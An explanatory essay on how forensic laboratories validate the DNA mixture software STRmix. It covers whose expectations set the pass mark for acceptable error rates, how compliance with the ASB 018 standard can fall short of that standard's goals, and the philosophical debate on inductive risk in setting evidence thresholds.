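# Whose expectations define acceptable AI performance: developers, laboratories, customers and the people affected

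## What an audit tests and who has a stake in the result

An audit of an AI system compares how the system performs with an expectation of how it should perform. That expectation may come from the company that built the system, the organisation that runs it, the customer who pays for it or the people it produces results about, and these parties often want different things.

In 2024 the Maryland State Police finished testing STRmix, a program that forensic laboratories use to judge whether a person's DNA is in a crime-scene sample. The program sometimes pointed to people whose DNA was absent, at rates of up to 1.3%, and sometimes missed people whose DNA was present, at rates of up to 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of five reports on such tests. People with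 different stakes in the result might expect different things of the software. A laboratory manager might think 1.3% is low, but a defendant might disagree if the DNA is the main evidence in the case, and a detective might care more about the 16%.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment that measures a target against "articulated expectations", with the aim of accountability. "Independent" means the assessors are separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target is a specific system, ideally one in real use. "Articulated" means somebody has stated what the system ought to do. Accountability means the result should inform a judgement with consequences, such as a decision to stop using the system. The definition does not specify what the expectations must be, so an assessment can count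 as an audit no matter whose expectations it applies.

### Validation as a kind of audit

Forensic scientists call the testing of a method before use validation, and it has two stages. In developmental validation, the developer establishes that a new method works and under what conditions. In internal validation, each laboratory that wants to use the method tests it again with its own instruments and procedures, because equipment differs between laboratories. *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data*, from New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, lists seven groups of settings that the laboratory had to fix for its own equipment before testing could begin. The FBI requires internal validation, according to *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, draft guidance from SWGDAM, a working group of DNA analysts.

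An older set of FBI rules, *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs*, defined internal validation as gathering data to show that methods "perform as expected in the laboratory". The Maryland phrase is close to that definition, which doesn't specify whose expectations the methods should meet.

Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as an audit, and it fits the definition, since the laboratory did not build the software. The independence goes no further than that: the same laboratory plans to use the software in its own cases. ("Laboratory" here always means the forensic organisation that runs the software. The companies known as AI labs are developers.)

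### How the software arrives at a number

A forensic DNA profile covers a limited number of sites in a person's DNA. At each site a person has at most two different alleles, or variants, one from each parent. An analyst who sees more than two at several sites is probably looking at a mixture of DNA from more than one person. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares separating the contributors to reading several overlapping fingerprints. Tiny samples make this harder because the laboratory has to copy the DNA many times before measuring it, and when it starts from only a few cells it can lose a real allele or pick up a false one.

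Older methods treated each combination of alleles as either possible or impossible. Probabilistic genotyping software (PGS) instead gives each combination a weight, so it can allow for missing or spurious alleles. Jin and colleagues report that it first appeared in a US courtroom in 2009. According to the makers of STRmix, one such program, 91 US laboratories were using it by March 2025, and laboratories worldwide had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

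The analyst supplies a good deal of what goes in: an estimate of how many people contributed, a view on which signals are real, and the two explanations that the software is to compare. For a three-person mixture, the first explanation (H1) might be that the suspect and two unknown people left the DNA, and the second (H2) that three unknown people did. The output is a likelihood ratio (LR), the probability of the DNA evidence E under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second:

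LR = Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio multiplies the odds given by the other evidence. If those odds were 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, so the suspect is still an unlikely source. Treating the ratio itself as the odds that the suspect contributed is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

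Butler and colleagues stress that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. They reproduce an example in which the same data, from two sites, gave a ratio of 4,143 on the assumption that the victim's DNA was in the mixture, and a ratio of 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother. A laboratory therefore cannot check a ratio against a correct answer. It can instead mix DNA from known donors, run comparisons with those donors and with other people, and count how often the ratio falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of non-contributors the software wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of true contributors it misses.

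### One sample, from crime scene to trial

Suppose police find a pistol near a shooting and swab the grip. Long before then, a developer paid to build the software used to analyze the sample and chose its statistical model. The developer earns its money from laboratories, and a serious flaw exposed in one case would threaten its sales everywhere.

The laboratory pays for the software and for the staff time needed to validate it. Its managers decide which kinds of sample to accept and how high a ratio must be before an analyst may report it as supporting evidence. The analyst decides how many people's DNA is on the pistol. The laboratory and the analyst could both lose credibility in court if their results prove wrong, but a laboratory that rejects too many samples will disappoint the police who sent them.

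The police choose whose DNA to compare with the swab, and the prosecutor decides whether to charge. Their budgets or other public money pay for the test. They can pursue the wrong person because of a false positive or lose a sound case because of a false negative.

The suspect, now a defendant, did not choose or pay for the software but could go to prison for years. The defendant's main remaining decision is how to plead, perhaps taking the software's number into account. The defence lawyer decides whether to contest that number and may have to raise money for an expert who can read a validation report. The lawyer risks missing a real flaw or spending a small budget on a challenge that fails.

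A judge pays nothing and decides whether the jury may hear the evidence. Jin and colleagues note that federal courts excluded PGS results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples lay outside the range the laboratories had validated. A judge who admits a bad result risks a wrongful verdict and a reversal on appeal. Jurors then weigh the ratio with the other evidence. If they misread it, they may convict an innocent person or free a guilty one, though they do not suffer the consequences themselves. The victim of the shooting has an interest in avoiding both mistakes but no say in any of these decisions.

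### Customers, users and everyone else

According to the foreword to the AAFS Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020), a US standard for validating PGS, the purpose of validation is to allow "customers of forensic science service providers" to have confidence in the evidence. A customer is whoever pays for the system or for the service that uses it, and Jin and colleagues interpret the standard's "customers" as people such as prosecutors. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the system performs, whether or not they pay. Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard*, which announced the same document, described a process that considers input from "all stakeholders" and named forensic scientists, the legal community, academia and manufacturers. That list includes defendants, if at all, only as part of "the legal community".

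A user operates the system or works with its output, and an affected person is someone the system produces a result about. With STRmix, the analyst is a user and the defendant is an affected person.

CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), from a UK government body that advised on data and AI, draws similar lines for AI in general. It separates developers, the executives who buy or deploy a system, frontline users and affected individuals. The roles carry over to a tool that screens job applicants and to a chatbot:

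| Role | DNA software | Hiring tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Maker of the software | Vendor of the tool | Company that trains the model |
| Deployer | Forensic laboratory | Employer | The developer, or a business that offers the chatbot on its website |
| Customer | Laboratory, for the software; police and prosecutors, for the test | Employer | Subscriber, or the business |
| User | DNA analyst | Recruiter | Person typing |
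| Affected person | Defendant | Job applicant | Person typing, and anyone the answers concern |

A chatbot's user is usually the person its answers affect, and one who dislikes them can often switch to a rival. An applicant can at best apply elsewhere, and a defendant cannot even do that. Dissatisfied customers can stop paying, so a developer has a commercial reason to learn what they expect, but no comparable reason to ask defendants or rejected applicants. People disagree about whether that should change, and there are serious arguments for putting each party first.

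Responsibility can also go unclaimed when developers and buyers each assign it to the other. CDEI observed that developers tend to say they only make a tool and buyers must use it properly, while buyers say developers must make it work.

### Where expectations enter an audit

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and sorted 390 auditing tools into seven stages of an audit. Jin and colleagues drew on that scheme for the five stages they applied to DNA software, each of which involves somebody's expectations: scope, choice of criteria, performance analysis, judgment and communication.

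An audit's scope determines whether it tests the software alone or also the analysts who use it. The New York laboratory had several analysts agree on the number of contributors to each test mixture, because in real cases nobody knows the true number. They counted too few people in 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures. The laboratory then compared the software's reading of the five-person mixtures with the people whose DNA was in them. Of 150 such comparisons, 54 came out below 1, and all 54 involved mixtures with too low a count. Where the analysts had counted correctly, all 25 comparisons came out above 1. An auditor who gave the software the true count would exclude the analysts' errors from the test, but the result in a defendant's case depends on the analyst as well as the program.

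Choosing an audit's criteria means writing down what is expected of the system. Birhane and colleagues observe that criteria can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule for hiring tools, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. That rule covers only one expectation, since an employer can satisfy it with a tool that rejects well-qualified people from every group. Practitioners find it hard to choose criteria. One civil-society auditor whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed asked, "What are we auditing for?" Their catalogue included 75 statements of principle and only six methods for setting standards together with the people affected.

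Anyone analyzing a system's performance has to decide in advance which situations matter. For its main experiment, the New York laboratory compared its mixtures with 10,000 simulated non-contributors, generated from a population's allele frequencies. These profiles represent unrelated people, so the results give little guidance when a defendant says that a brother left the DNA, because close relatives share more alleles than unrelated people do.

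At the judgment stage, someone must decide whether the results are good enough, for example by calling them "as expected". How the results are communicated then determines who can challenge that decision. Butler and colleagues found that laboratories' public validation data lacked the detail outsiders need to assess reliability independently, so a defence expert must largely rely on the laboratory's own conclusion.

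### From a criterion to a pass mark

Four terms are easy to run together, and the New York figures help to separate them. Take as the criterion that the software should very seldom implicate someone whose DNA is absent. The false positive rate is a measure of that. To calculate it, the laboratory needs a decision threshold, the likelihood ratio at which a result starts to count as positive. In about 3.69 million comparisons with non-contributors, NYC OCME found:

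| Decision threshold (LR) | Non-contributors at or above it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,864 | 0.65% |
| 10 | 1,642 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00003% |

The pass mark, the rate that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance, cannot be derived from the table. Suppose a court would accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. On the same data, the software fails with a threshold of 1 and passes with a threshold of 10. If the court would accept 1%, the software passes at every threshold shown.

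Raising the threshold can increase, but never reduce, the share of true contributors who go unidentified. Of 1,076 comparisons with true contributors, 177 (16%) had a ratio below 1. A threshold of 1,000 would also miss any with a ratio between 1 and 1,000. If the maximum acceptable miss rate were 10%, the software would fail at all four thresholds.

The laboratory chose 1,000 after seeing these results, because 99.9999% of the non-contributors' ratios lay below it. That is a reasonable way to pick a threshold, but the same data cannot then serve as an independent check on it. Its analysts now report any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as supporting neither side.

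The only non-contributor above the threshold happened to share alleles with the two real contributors and had a ratio of 5,472. The laboratory's casework procedure, which allows for statistical uncertainty and relatives and takes the lowest figure from four population groups, reduced the ratio to 247. New York would report that as no support either way. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, described by Butler and colleagues, 247 is "moderate support" for the view that this person's DNA was in the sample.

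## How DNA software audits complied without saying whose expectations they met

The New York laboratory chose its threshold of 1,000 after seeing its results. The AAFS Standards Board's 2020 standard, ANSI/ASB Standard 018, would not have prevented this. It defines validation partly as assurance that a process will meet "its predetermined specifications", but does not require laboratories to write any specifications down. Nevertheless, in *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting results from DNA software.

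Jin and colleagues asked how an audit could comply with ASB 018 and still fall short of the standard's purpose. All five reports they examined could pass as compliant. But the reports often didn't define acceptable performance, and none mentioned what the laboratory's customers needed or thought.

### Five reports and two yardsticks

All five reports cover STRmix and came from a voluntary repository kept by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. New York's laboratory wrote two of them (2016 and 2021), and the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2018), the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024) wrote one each. The five reports total more than 280 pages.

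Jin and colleagues first checked whether each report complied. In ASB 018 the word "shall" marks a mandatory provision and "should" a recommendation, so they listed every "shall" that applies to internal validation and turned most of them into questions about the reports. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading that was easiest to satisfy:

| Requirement in ASB 018 | Enough to comply, on the study's reading |
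|---|---|
| Perform "sufficient studies" to address variability | Two samples that capture one source of variability |
| "Consider" the effect of counting too many or too few contributors | Any part of the report that considers it |
| Evaluate inputs that vary from run to run | Any experiment that changes one input |
| Choose samples in light of the software's intended use | A claim that the samples suited that use |

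They concluded that a laboratory could not breach two of the provisions. One forbids it to go beyond the conditions covered in developmental validation, but the standard defines that term so broadly that the laboratory's own study would count.

They then compared the reports with the goals of the standard, ASB 018. The standard doesn't list its goals, so they inferred these from its text and its accompanying factsheet, sorting the relevant passages into themes for each of the five audit stages. They sorted the practices in the reports the same way, then went back to the standard to find the wording that allowed the practices to diverge from the goals.

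### Whose confidence the standard is meant to secure

The foreword to ASB 018 ties validation to customers' confidence in the evidence. Jin and colleagues infer from this that an audit should judge the software by customers' standards of acceptability, not the developer's or the laboratory's.

That is a reasonable inference, though the foreword does not strictly imply it. A laboratory could say that its customers want competent scientists to set the pass mark for them, just as people trust engineers to choose a bridge's safety margin. But anyone can look up the engineers' margin, while a prosecutor could not learn from the Maryland report what error rate the scientists had decided to tolerate.

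The standard does not define "customer" and never uses the broader word "stakeholder". Jin and colleagues read "customer" to mean only those who pay for a laboratory's services, which would exclude defendants, judges, jurors and victims. On that reading, a defence lawyer would count only if they paid a laboratory for a test. A laboratory could therefore ask prosecutors what error rates they would accept, adopt their answer, and fully meet the inferred goal without consulting anyone on the other side.

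The study departs from this reading when it faults the Maryland laboratory for not considering how a defence attorney's view of acceptable error rates might differ from a prosecutor's. The complaint is fair, but it depends on counting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the result, and the foreword mentions only customers.

A laboratory that read other descriptions of ASB 018 to learn whose expectations to meet would get different answers. The announcement in Forensic Magazine promised more confidence to "the criminal justice system", which would include the defence. The *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020*, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the Standards Board's parent body, describes validation as necessary for confidence in the results but doesn't say who should have that confidence.

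### The Maryland result

Of the five reports, only Maryland's claims compliance with ASB 018, so it is the fairest example of an audit done with the standard in mind. The laboratory tested version 2.9.1 of STRmix on samples that included 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures. It used the phrase "as expected" for tests in which the software wrongly flagged up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors. It also used the phrase for true contributors in general, noting that a "high" percentage had ratios supporting their presence.

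To check that judgement, a reader would need to know what the laboratory expected, and Jin and colleagues found no statement of it. If the laboratory had written beforehand that STRmix must support at least 90% of true contributors in every type of mixture, a miss rate of 16% would have failed. The laboratory would then have had to refuse some samples, change its procedure or explain why it was lowering the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the same result would have passed. Because the laboratory wrote no figure, it could also have described a miss rate of 25% with the phrase "as expected", which means only that the results did not surprise the people who ran the test.

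The number of samples matters too. Seventeen five-person mixtures allow at most 85 comparisons with true contributors. If the software missed 14 of those, the measured miss rate would be 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 26%. The interval should be wider still, because comparisons from the same mixture are not independent. A laboratory that accepted a miss rate of up to 20% could not tell from such a test whether the software had met that limit. New York's 2021 tests used 40 five-person mixtures. ASB 018 allows both numbers because it sets no minimum. It also does not require a laboratory to explain why its samples are enough, and none of the five laboratories did.

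### "High", "close" and "intuitive"

A criterion is falsifiable if someone can describe, before the test, a result that would fail it. Jin and colleagues found that the laboratories often used words for which nobody could do this. The right-hand column below gives versions that could fail. The figures in it are only illustrations:

| Wording | What is missing | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
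| True contributors' ratios "should be high" | How high, and for how many of them | At least 95% of true contributors score above 1,000 |
| Ratios from repeated runs "remain close" | How close | No two runs differ by more than a factor of 10 |
| Results are "intuitive" | To whom | The software gives the donor's true genotype at least 99% of the weight |

Repeated runs give different results because the software relies partly on random sampling. In its 2016 report, the New York laboratory found that the ratios stayed within a factor of ten, except for the four-person mixture. If the laboratory had set that limit in advance, the four-person mixture would have failed. Instead, it mentioned the exception in a sentence concluding that the values were close.

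By 2021 the range was wider. NYC OCME reported that repeated runs agreed to within one to four orders of magnitude, so two runs on the same data could differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but that the differences never changed the conclusion an analyst would report. It is sensible to focus on the conclusion, because a fall from 10^24 to 10^20 makes no practical difference, whereas a fall from 100,000 to 10 would turn supporting evidence into an inconclusive result. "No repeated run may change the reported conclusion" would have been a good criterion if the laboratory had adopted it before the test.

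The word "intuitive" came from outside the laboratory, in the SWGDAM guidelines that NYC OCME followed. Under these guidelines, laboratories should determine whether the software's results are intuitive and consistent with older methods of interpretation. This makes the analyst's judgement the standard, but analysts can be wrong, as one of New York's own experiments showed. Five analysts looked at ten samples, each paired with a person's profile, and judged by eye whether that person had contributed. One sample was a five-person mixture paired with someone whose DNA was not in it. Three analysts included that person, and the other two hesitated between "inconclusive" and "included". STRmix gave a ratio of 0.03, which correctly favours exclusion, though the laboratory would report it as inconclusive. The laboratory concluded that the analysts' overall conclusions were in line with the software's.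 On this sample, however, the software did better than the analysts, and a strict test of agreement with them would have counted against it.

Some of the tests could have produced a clear failure. NYC OCME calculated the likelihood ratios for six single-person samples in a spreadsheet supplied by STRmix's developers and compared them with the program's results. The figures matched at every site. However, a clean sample from one person is the easiest kind to interpret. ASB 018 also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable for this check, but Jin and colleagues found that none of the five laboratories used them for it.

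The standard permits all of this because it only requires a laboratory to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity here means how well the software supports including people who contributed DNA, and specificity means how well it excludes people who did not. A laboratory can address sensitivity by measuring it, without setting a minimum. The phrase "predetermined specifications" might have required a minimum, but it appears only in the definition of validation, which is not binding.

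### How errors became "not unexpected"

Most of the laboratories avoided the word "failure" for wrong answers, and none described any result as unacceptable. NYC OCME found that some true contributors had ratios below 1 and some non-contributors had ratios above 1, and wrote that these results were "not unexpected". It wrote that the one non-contributor ratio above 1,000 came from chance sharing of alleles and "was not a failure of STRmix".

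In each case the laboratory found a cause for the error and then treated the error as expected. The causes are real, since alleles do go undetected in small amounts of DNA and strangers do share some alleles. But knowing why an error happened doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. If a defendant matched a crime-scene sample by chance, the laboratory's ability to explain the coincidence would not make the defendant any better off.

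The laboratories do have a statistical point on their side, and a little algebra makes it precise. Even a perfect program must give some non-contributors a ratio above 1 when the evidence is ambiguous. Take all the DNA results E that could arise if the person did not contribute (H2), and average the likelihood ratio over them, weighting each result by its probability under H2:

Σ Pr(E | H2) × [Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)] = Σ Pr(E | H1) ≤ 1

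The average cannot exceed 1, because the probabilities of all possible results under H1 add up to 1. So at most one non-contributor in 1,000 can have a ratio of 1,000 or more, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, at most 1/x of non-contributors can have a ratio of x or more. The same reasoning holds when the mixture stays fixed and the comparison profiles vary, as they did in New York.

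In New York's 3.69 million comparisons, this limit would allow about 369,000 ratios of 10 or more, 36,900 of 100 or more and 3,690 of 1,000 or more. The actual numbers were 1,642, 70 and 1. NYC OCME could have written the limit down in advance, and the software would have passed easily. Instead, it said the experiment aimed to see the range of ratios and how the amount of DNA affected them, so no result could have counted as a failure.

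A limit of this kind tests whether a program's ratios overstate the evidence, but it doesn't determine how many false positives a court should accept. "Expected" can mean predicted by theory or required by someone, and the laboratories moved from the first meaning to the second without giving a reason.

### Failures the tests could not show

An audit can also obscure failures by leaving out the step where they occur. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave STRmix the true number of contributors to each test mixture. Maryland's 16% miss rate therefore came from a test in which the software had information it would not have in casework.

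New York's analysts had to estimate the number of contributors, and their results suggest how much being given the true number can matter. In NYC OCME's data for all the samples in the laboratory's main experiment, true contributors scored below 1 in 39 of 676 comparisons (6%) where the estimate was right, and in 136 of 326 (42%) where it was too low. Some of the difference is probably because mixtures that are hard to count are also hard to interpret. Even so, an audit that supplies the true number would miss much of the problem.

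A laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without ever measuring how often the analyst and the software together get the answer wrong. The standard defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. It also has separate requirements for performance and for the inputs that analysts choose, so a laboratory can measure error rates with perfect inputs, then vary the inputs in another experiment and note whether the likelihood ratios go up or down.

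Laboratories also relied on analysts to catch errors without testing whether they would. NYC OCME ran 34 single-person samples that contained more DNA than its procedure calls for, which can overload the measuring equipment. In five, STRmix gave the true donor a likelihood ratio of 0, a complete exclusion, and three others failed to run. The laboratory wrote that trained analysts would recognise such results and rerun the sample at a lower concentration. They may well do so, since the odd pairings of alleles are visible in the output, but Jin and colleagues point out that the laboratory did not test this.

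Error rates can leave out runs that never finish. NYC OCME's analysts correctly counted five contributors in 15 mixtures, but only five of those mixtures appear in the results table. NYC OCME later says that some five-person samples did not run in this experiment, and links this to computing power. The perfect score for these mixtures therefore rests on 25 comparisons from five samples.

Other tests used easier material than ASB 018 seems meant to require. The standard requires laboratories to include compromised DNA in their tests, such as degraded samples and samples containing inhibitors, which are substances that interfere with the copying of DNA. In 2021 the New York laboratory tested real samples with very little DNA, but it simulated degradation and inhibition by editing the data files of two single-person samples. It then checked the ratio only for the true donor, so this test could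 not show whether degradation makes the software more likely to implicate someone else.

There are also signs that the developer ran parts of some audits. In a memo at the start of the Colorado report, the laboratory's quality director states that ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped to develop STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the validation. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on New York's 2016 report. Jin and colleagues treat this as a sign of the developer's involvement and do not claim to know how far it went. If ESR's staff estimated the numbers of contributors, the tests provide little evidence of how well Colorado's analysts would do so, and the case for calling internal validation an independent audit is weaker. ASB 018 requires the laboratory to validate the system, but most of its detailed requirements apply to "studies" and do not specify who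 must carry them out.

### From errors to limits on use

The standard defines internal validation to include "the determination of limitations of the system", and the AAFS factsheet refers to the range of DNA profiles on which a program "may be used effectively". If an audit finds that the software does badly on some type of sample, one would expect the laboratory to stop using it on that type. Jin and colleagues found no report that set such a limit. After several false negatives, for instance, the Colorado report advised analysts to "exhibit caution".

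New York's data would have supported a limit. These are NYC OCME's results by the true number of people in the mixture:

| People in the mixture | Mixtures tested | Mixtures where analysts counted too few | True contributors with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 169 | 15 | 40 of 336 (12%) |
| 3 | 90 | 9 | 23 of 270 (9%) |
| 4 | 80 | 37 | 60 of 316 (19%) |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 54 of 150 (36%) |

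A laboratory that would accept a miss rate of at most 20% would use the software for mixtures of up to four people and reject five-person mixtures. With a 15% limit, it would also reject four-person mixtures. It would need a safety margin too, because analysts can't be sure how many people contributed to a mixture. The New York laboratory concluded that STRmix was suitable for its casework and excluded no type of sample.

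The laboratory did set an inconclusive range of 0.001 to 1,000. Jin and colleagues object that this does not restrict which samples the laboratory may analyze. They're right, but the range is still useful because all but one of the non-contributors who scored above 1 fall inside it. The laboratory also tried STRmix on 33 mock evidence samples, and the highest ratio for any non-contributor was 366, which gives the 1,000 threshold some independent support. The range is much less useful for preventing wrongful exclusions. Some true contributors scored 0, far below the bottom of the range, so analysts would report them as excluded. If the culprit's DNA is on the pistol, that mistake could lead the police to pursue someone else.

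The standard again allows this, because it does not define "limitations" or require a laboratory to list the ones it finds. However, the study's list of requirements omits requirement 4.3, under which a laboratory's interpretation protocols "shall be derived from internal validation studies". A laboratory might therefore record its limits in its casework manual and leave them out of the validation report.

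Some laboratories do seem to work this way. The North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Procedure for Fusion 6C Analysis and Interpretation* (2019) includes a form that lets its scientists interpret four-person mixtures after further in-house studies. The San Diego police laboratory's *Validation of the STRmix Software* (2016) describes extra tests that the laboratory ran so that it could take on more five-person mixtures. So the absence of limits from five validation reports does not prove that those laboratories accept every sample. But both documents record a laboratory extending its use of a method after more testing, and neither shows a laboratory giving up a type of sample because the software had done badly on it.

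### How much the study can support

Five reports are a small sample. Jin and colleagues estimate that around 100 such reports exist, based on the number of US laboratories that use STRmix. Their repository held only five, but others are public. NIST lists publicly accessible validation studies in a 2024 catalogue, and San Diego's police laboratory has also published its *STRmix v2.6 Validation and Performance Check* (2019). The five reports are not independent, because the laboratories drew on the same SWGDAM guidelines and a reporting template from STRmix's developers. This overlap makes it more likely that other STRmix laboratories write in the same way, but it is not evidence about laboratories that use a different program. The study does not cover STRmix's main rival, TrueAllele, whose maker published its own account of how the system complies with ASB 018 (Cybergenetics, 2023).

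The study's evidence about the standard's effect is limited because three of the reports predate ASB 018 and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. Those laboratories can hardly be blamed for missing the goals of a standard that did not yet exist or that they did not claim to follow. But their reports show that a laboratory could meet the standard without changing its existing practices. The three laboratories with older reports posted no updated versions after 2020, although the standard advises laboratories to review earlier validations.

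The method also tends to produce a wide gap between rules and goals, because Jin and colleagues read the requirements as permissively as they could and the goals quite ambitiously. They say they chose the permissive reading to find out what the standard could allow. An actual assessor might be stricter, and at least one laboratory seems to have been strict with itself. In the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, an entry covering the state police laboratory in Austin lists two provisions on documentation and conformance as not implemented until May 2025. The study treated the main documentation requirement as met simply because a report existed.

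The AAFS states that its factsheets are not meant to interpret any part of a standard, yet the study relies on one to interpret "limitations". In another version, the *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, the AAFS described the standard as a "minimum standard of practice", and a minimum is bound to allow audits that fall short of the ideal. However, a commenter on the draft warned the AAFS Standards Board that laboratories could comply with studies that were "wholly inadequate".

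Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, who co-wrote the study, often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of software. They write that this experience directed the study towards practices that create risks for defendants. They may therefore notice a laboratory's weaknesses sooner than its strengths, and the study gives little credit to the inconclusive range. But its main evidence is the laboratories' own wording, and the phrases it quotes from New York's 2021 report do appear there. The study is weaker on what laboratories do outside their reports, since a manager may have discussed error rates with prosecutors without writing it down.

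The finding about criteria holds up better against these objections than the others do, because it doesn't depend on who counts as a customer or on what the factsheet means. The report gives the Maryland conclusion without stating what result would have led the laboratory to a different one.

### The laboratories' case for flexibility

Laboratories have reasons to want loose rules. They use different chemical kits and instruments and receive different kinds of sample. An annex to ASB 018 notes that approaches, data and protocols will vary between laboratories, and the AAFS Standards Board deliberately left out minimum numbers of studies and samples. A rule written for a large city laboratory might be too expensive for a small one or require it to test mixtures it never accepts.

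Analysts also meet samples that no rule covers. *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (January 2026), a US crime laboratory's procedure, describes interpretation as a matter of professional judgement and expertise, and says that not every situation "can or should be covered by a pre-set rule". Its written criteria, which draw on validation studies, serve as a minimum. In an unusual case, an analyst who had to follow a fixed rule might reach a worse answer than one who could use their own judgement.

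Another argument against a single national pass mark is that it would reward laboratories for learning less about where the software fails. New York's overall miss rate was 16%, but it would have been 13% without the five-person mixtures. If a standard required every laboratory to keep its overall rate below 15%, New York could have passed by testing fewer hard samples.

After PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, questioned how well such software handles complex mixtures, STRmix's developers joined with laboratories to publish a reply, *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018). More test results can answer doubts about how often the software is wrong, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

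These are good arguments against making every laboratory use the same number, but not against making each laboratory choose its own number before testing, separately for each type of sample, and explain the choice. Analysts could still use judgement in unusual cases, and small laboratories could still limit themselves to simple mixtures. Jin and colleagues ask for roughly this. They would let laboratories choose the measure and the threshold, provided the laboratories state what counts as acceptable in terms that a result could contradict. A defence expert could then see the pass mark and argue that it was too lenient, although the laboratory would still have set it with no say from the defendant.

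## How the cost of errors leads each party to a different pass mark

A laboratory choosing a pass mark before testing has to judge how much harm a false positive does compared with a false negative. It can't learn this from more test results, and different parties have reason to judge it differently.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. A manufacturer might reasonably ship the buckles with 95% confidence, but nobody should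 sell the drug with only that much confidence that it isn't lethal. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Auditors who borrow a customary significance level from science, such as 5%, instead of choosing their own are relying on a decision about risk that somebody else made for other purposes. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's view that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels, which had become standard without much theoretical justification.

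Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting it themselves. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician inoculating a child needs more certainty than a veterinarian inoculating a monkey. If the scientist declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability.

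Reporting a likelihood ratio already follows much of this advice. The analyst gives the jury a ratio it can combine with the other evidence, without declaring that the defendant contributed to the sample. A laboratory could treat validation the same way, by publishing its error rates and letting each court decide whether they are acceptable.

An audit is finished only when somebody compares the error rates with an expectation. The laboratory also has to decide whether to use the software at all. On Jeffrey's argument, the value judgement is made by whoever acts on the result rather than whoever does the testing, but in internal validation the same laboratory does both. The two jobs are separated only if someone outside the laboratory sets the pass mark.

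The vaccine example is a reason not to give one verdict for every use. A false positive might waste a few days if detectives use a likelihood ratio only to decide whom to interview, but it could put someone in prison for years if a prosecutor presents the same ratio at trial. The New York laboratory's conclusion that STRmix was suitable for its casework covered both uses. Jeffrey accepted that a scientist might instead decide separately for each use, and a laboratory could do so by setting a stricter pass mark for trial evidence than for investigative leads.

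Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that 90% is the right figure, and that hypothesis could be wrong. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept even this kind of hypothesis, but considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to the proposal.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applied the objection to studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a central study in 1978. Another expert re-examined the slides of the rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three evaluations gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify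 some slides and decided by majority vote.

Counting every borderline slide as cancerous produces false positives, which may lead to needlessly strict regulation at the industry's expense, while counting none produces false negatives, which may leave the public exposed. The 1990 evaluation led Maine to relax its regulation. A regulator who saw only the final tumour rates could not have undone the pathologists' choices about borderline slides. DNA analysts make similar choices when they decide whether a faint signal is a real allele, so a laboratory's error rates already reflect some judgements about which mistakes to risk.

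Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake should affect how much evidence scientists demand, but are not themselves evidence for or against the hypothesis. Larger studies can reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas notes that even a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million.

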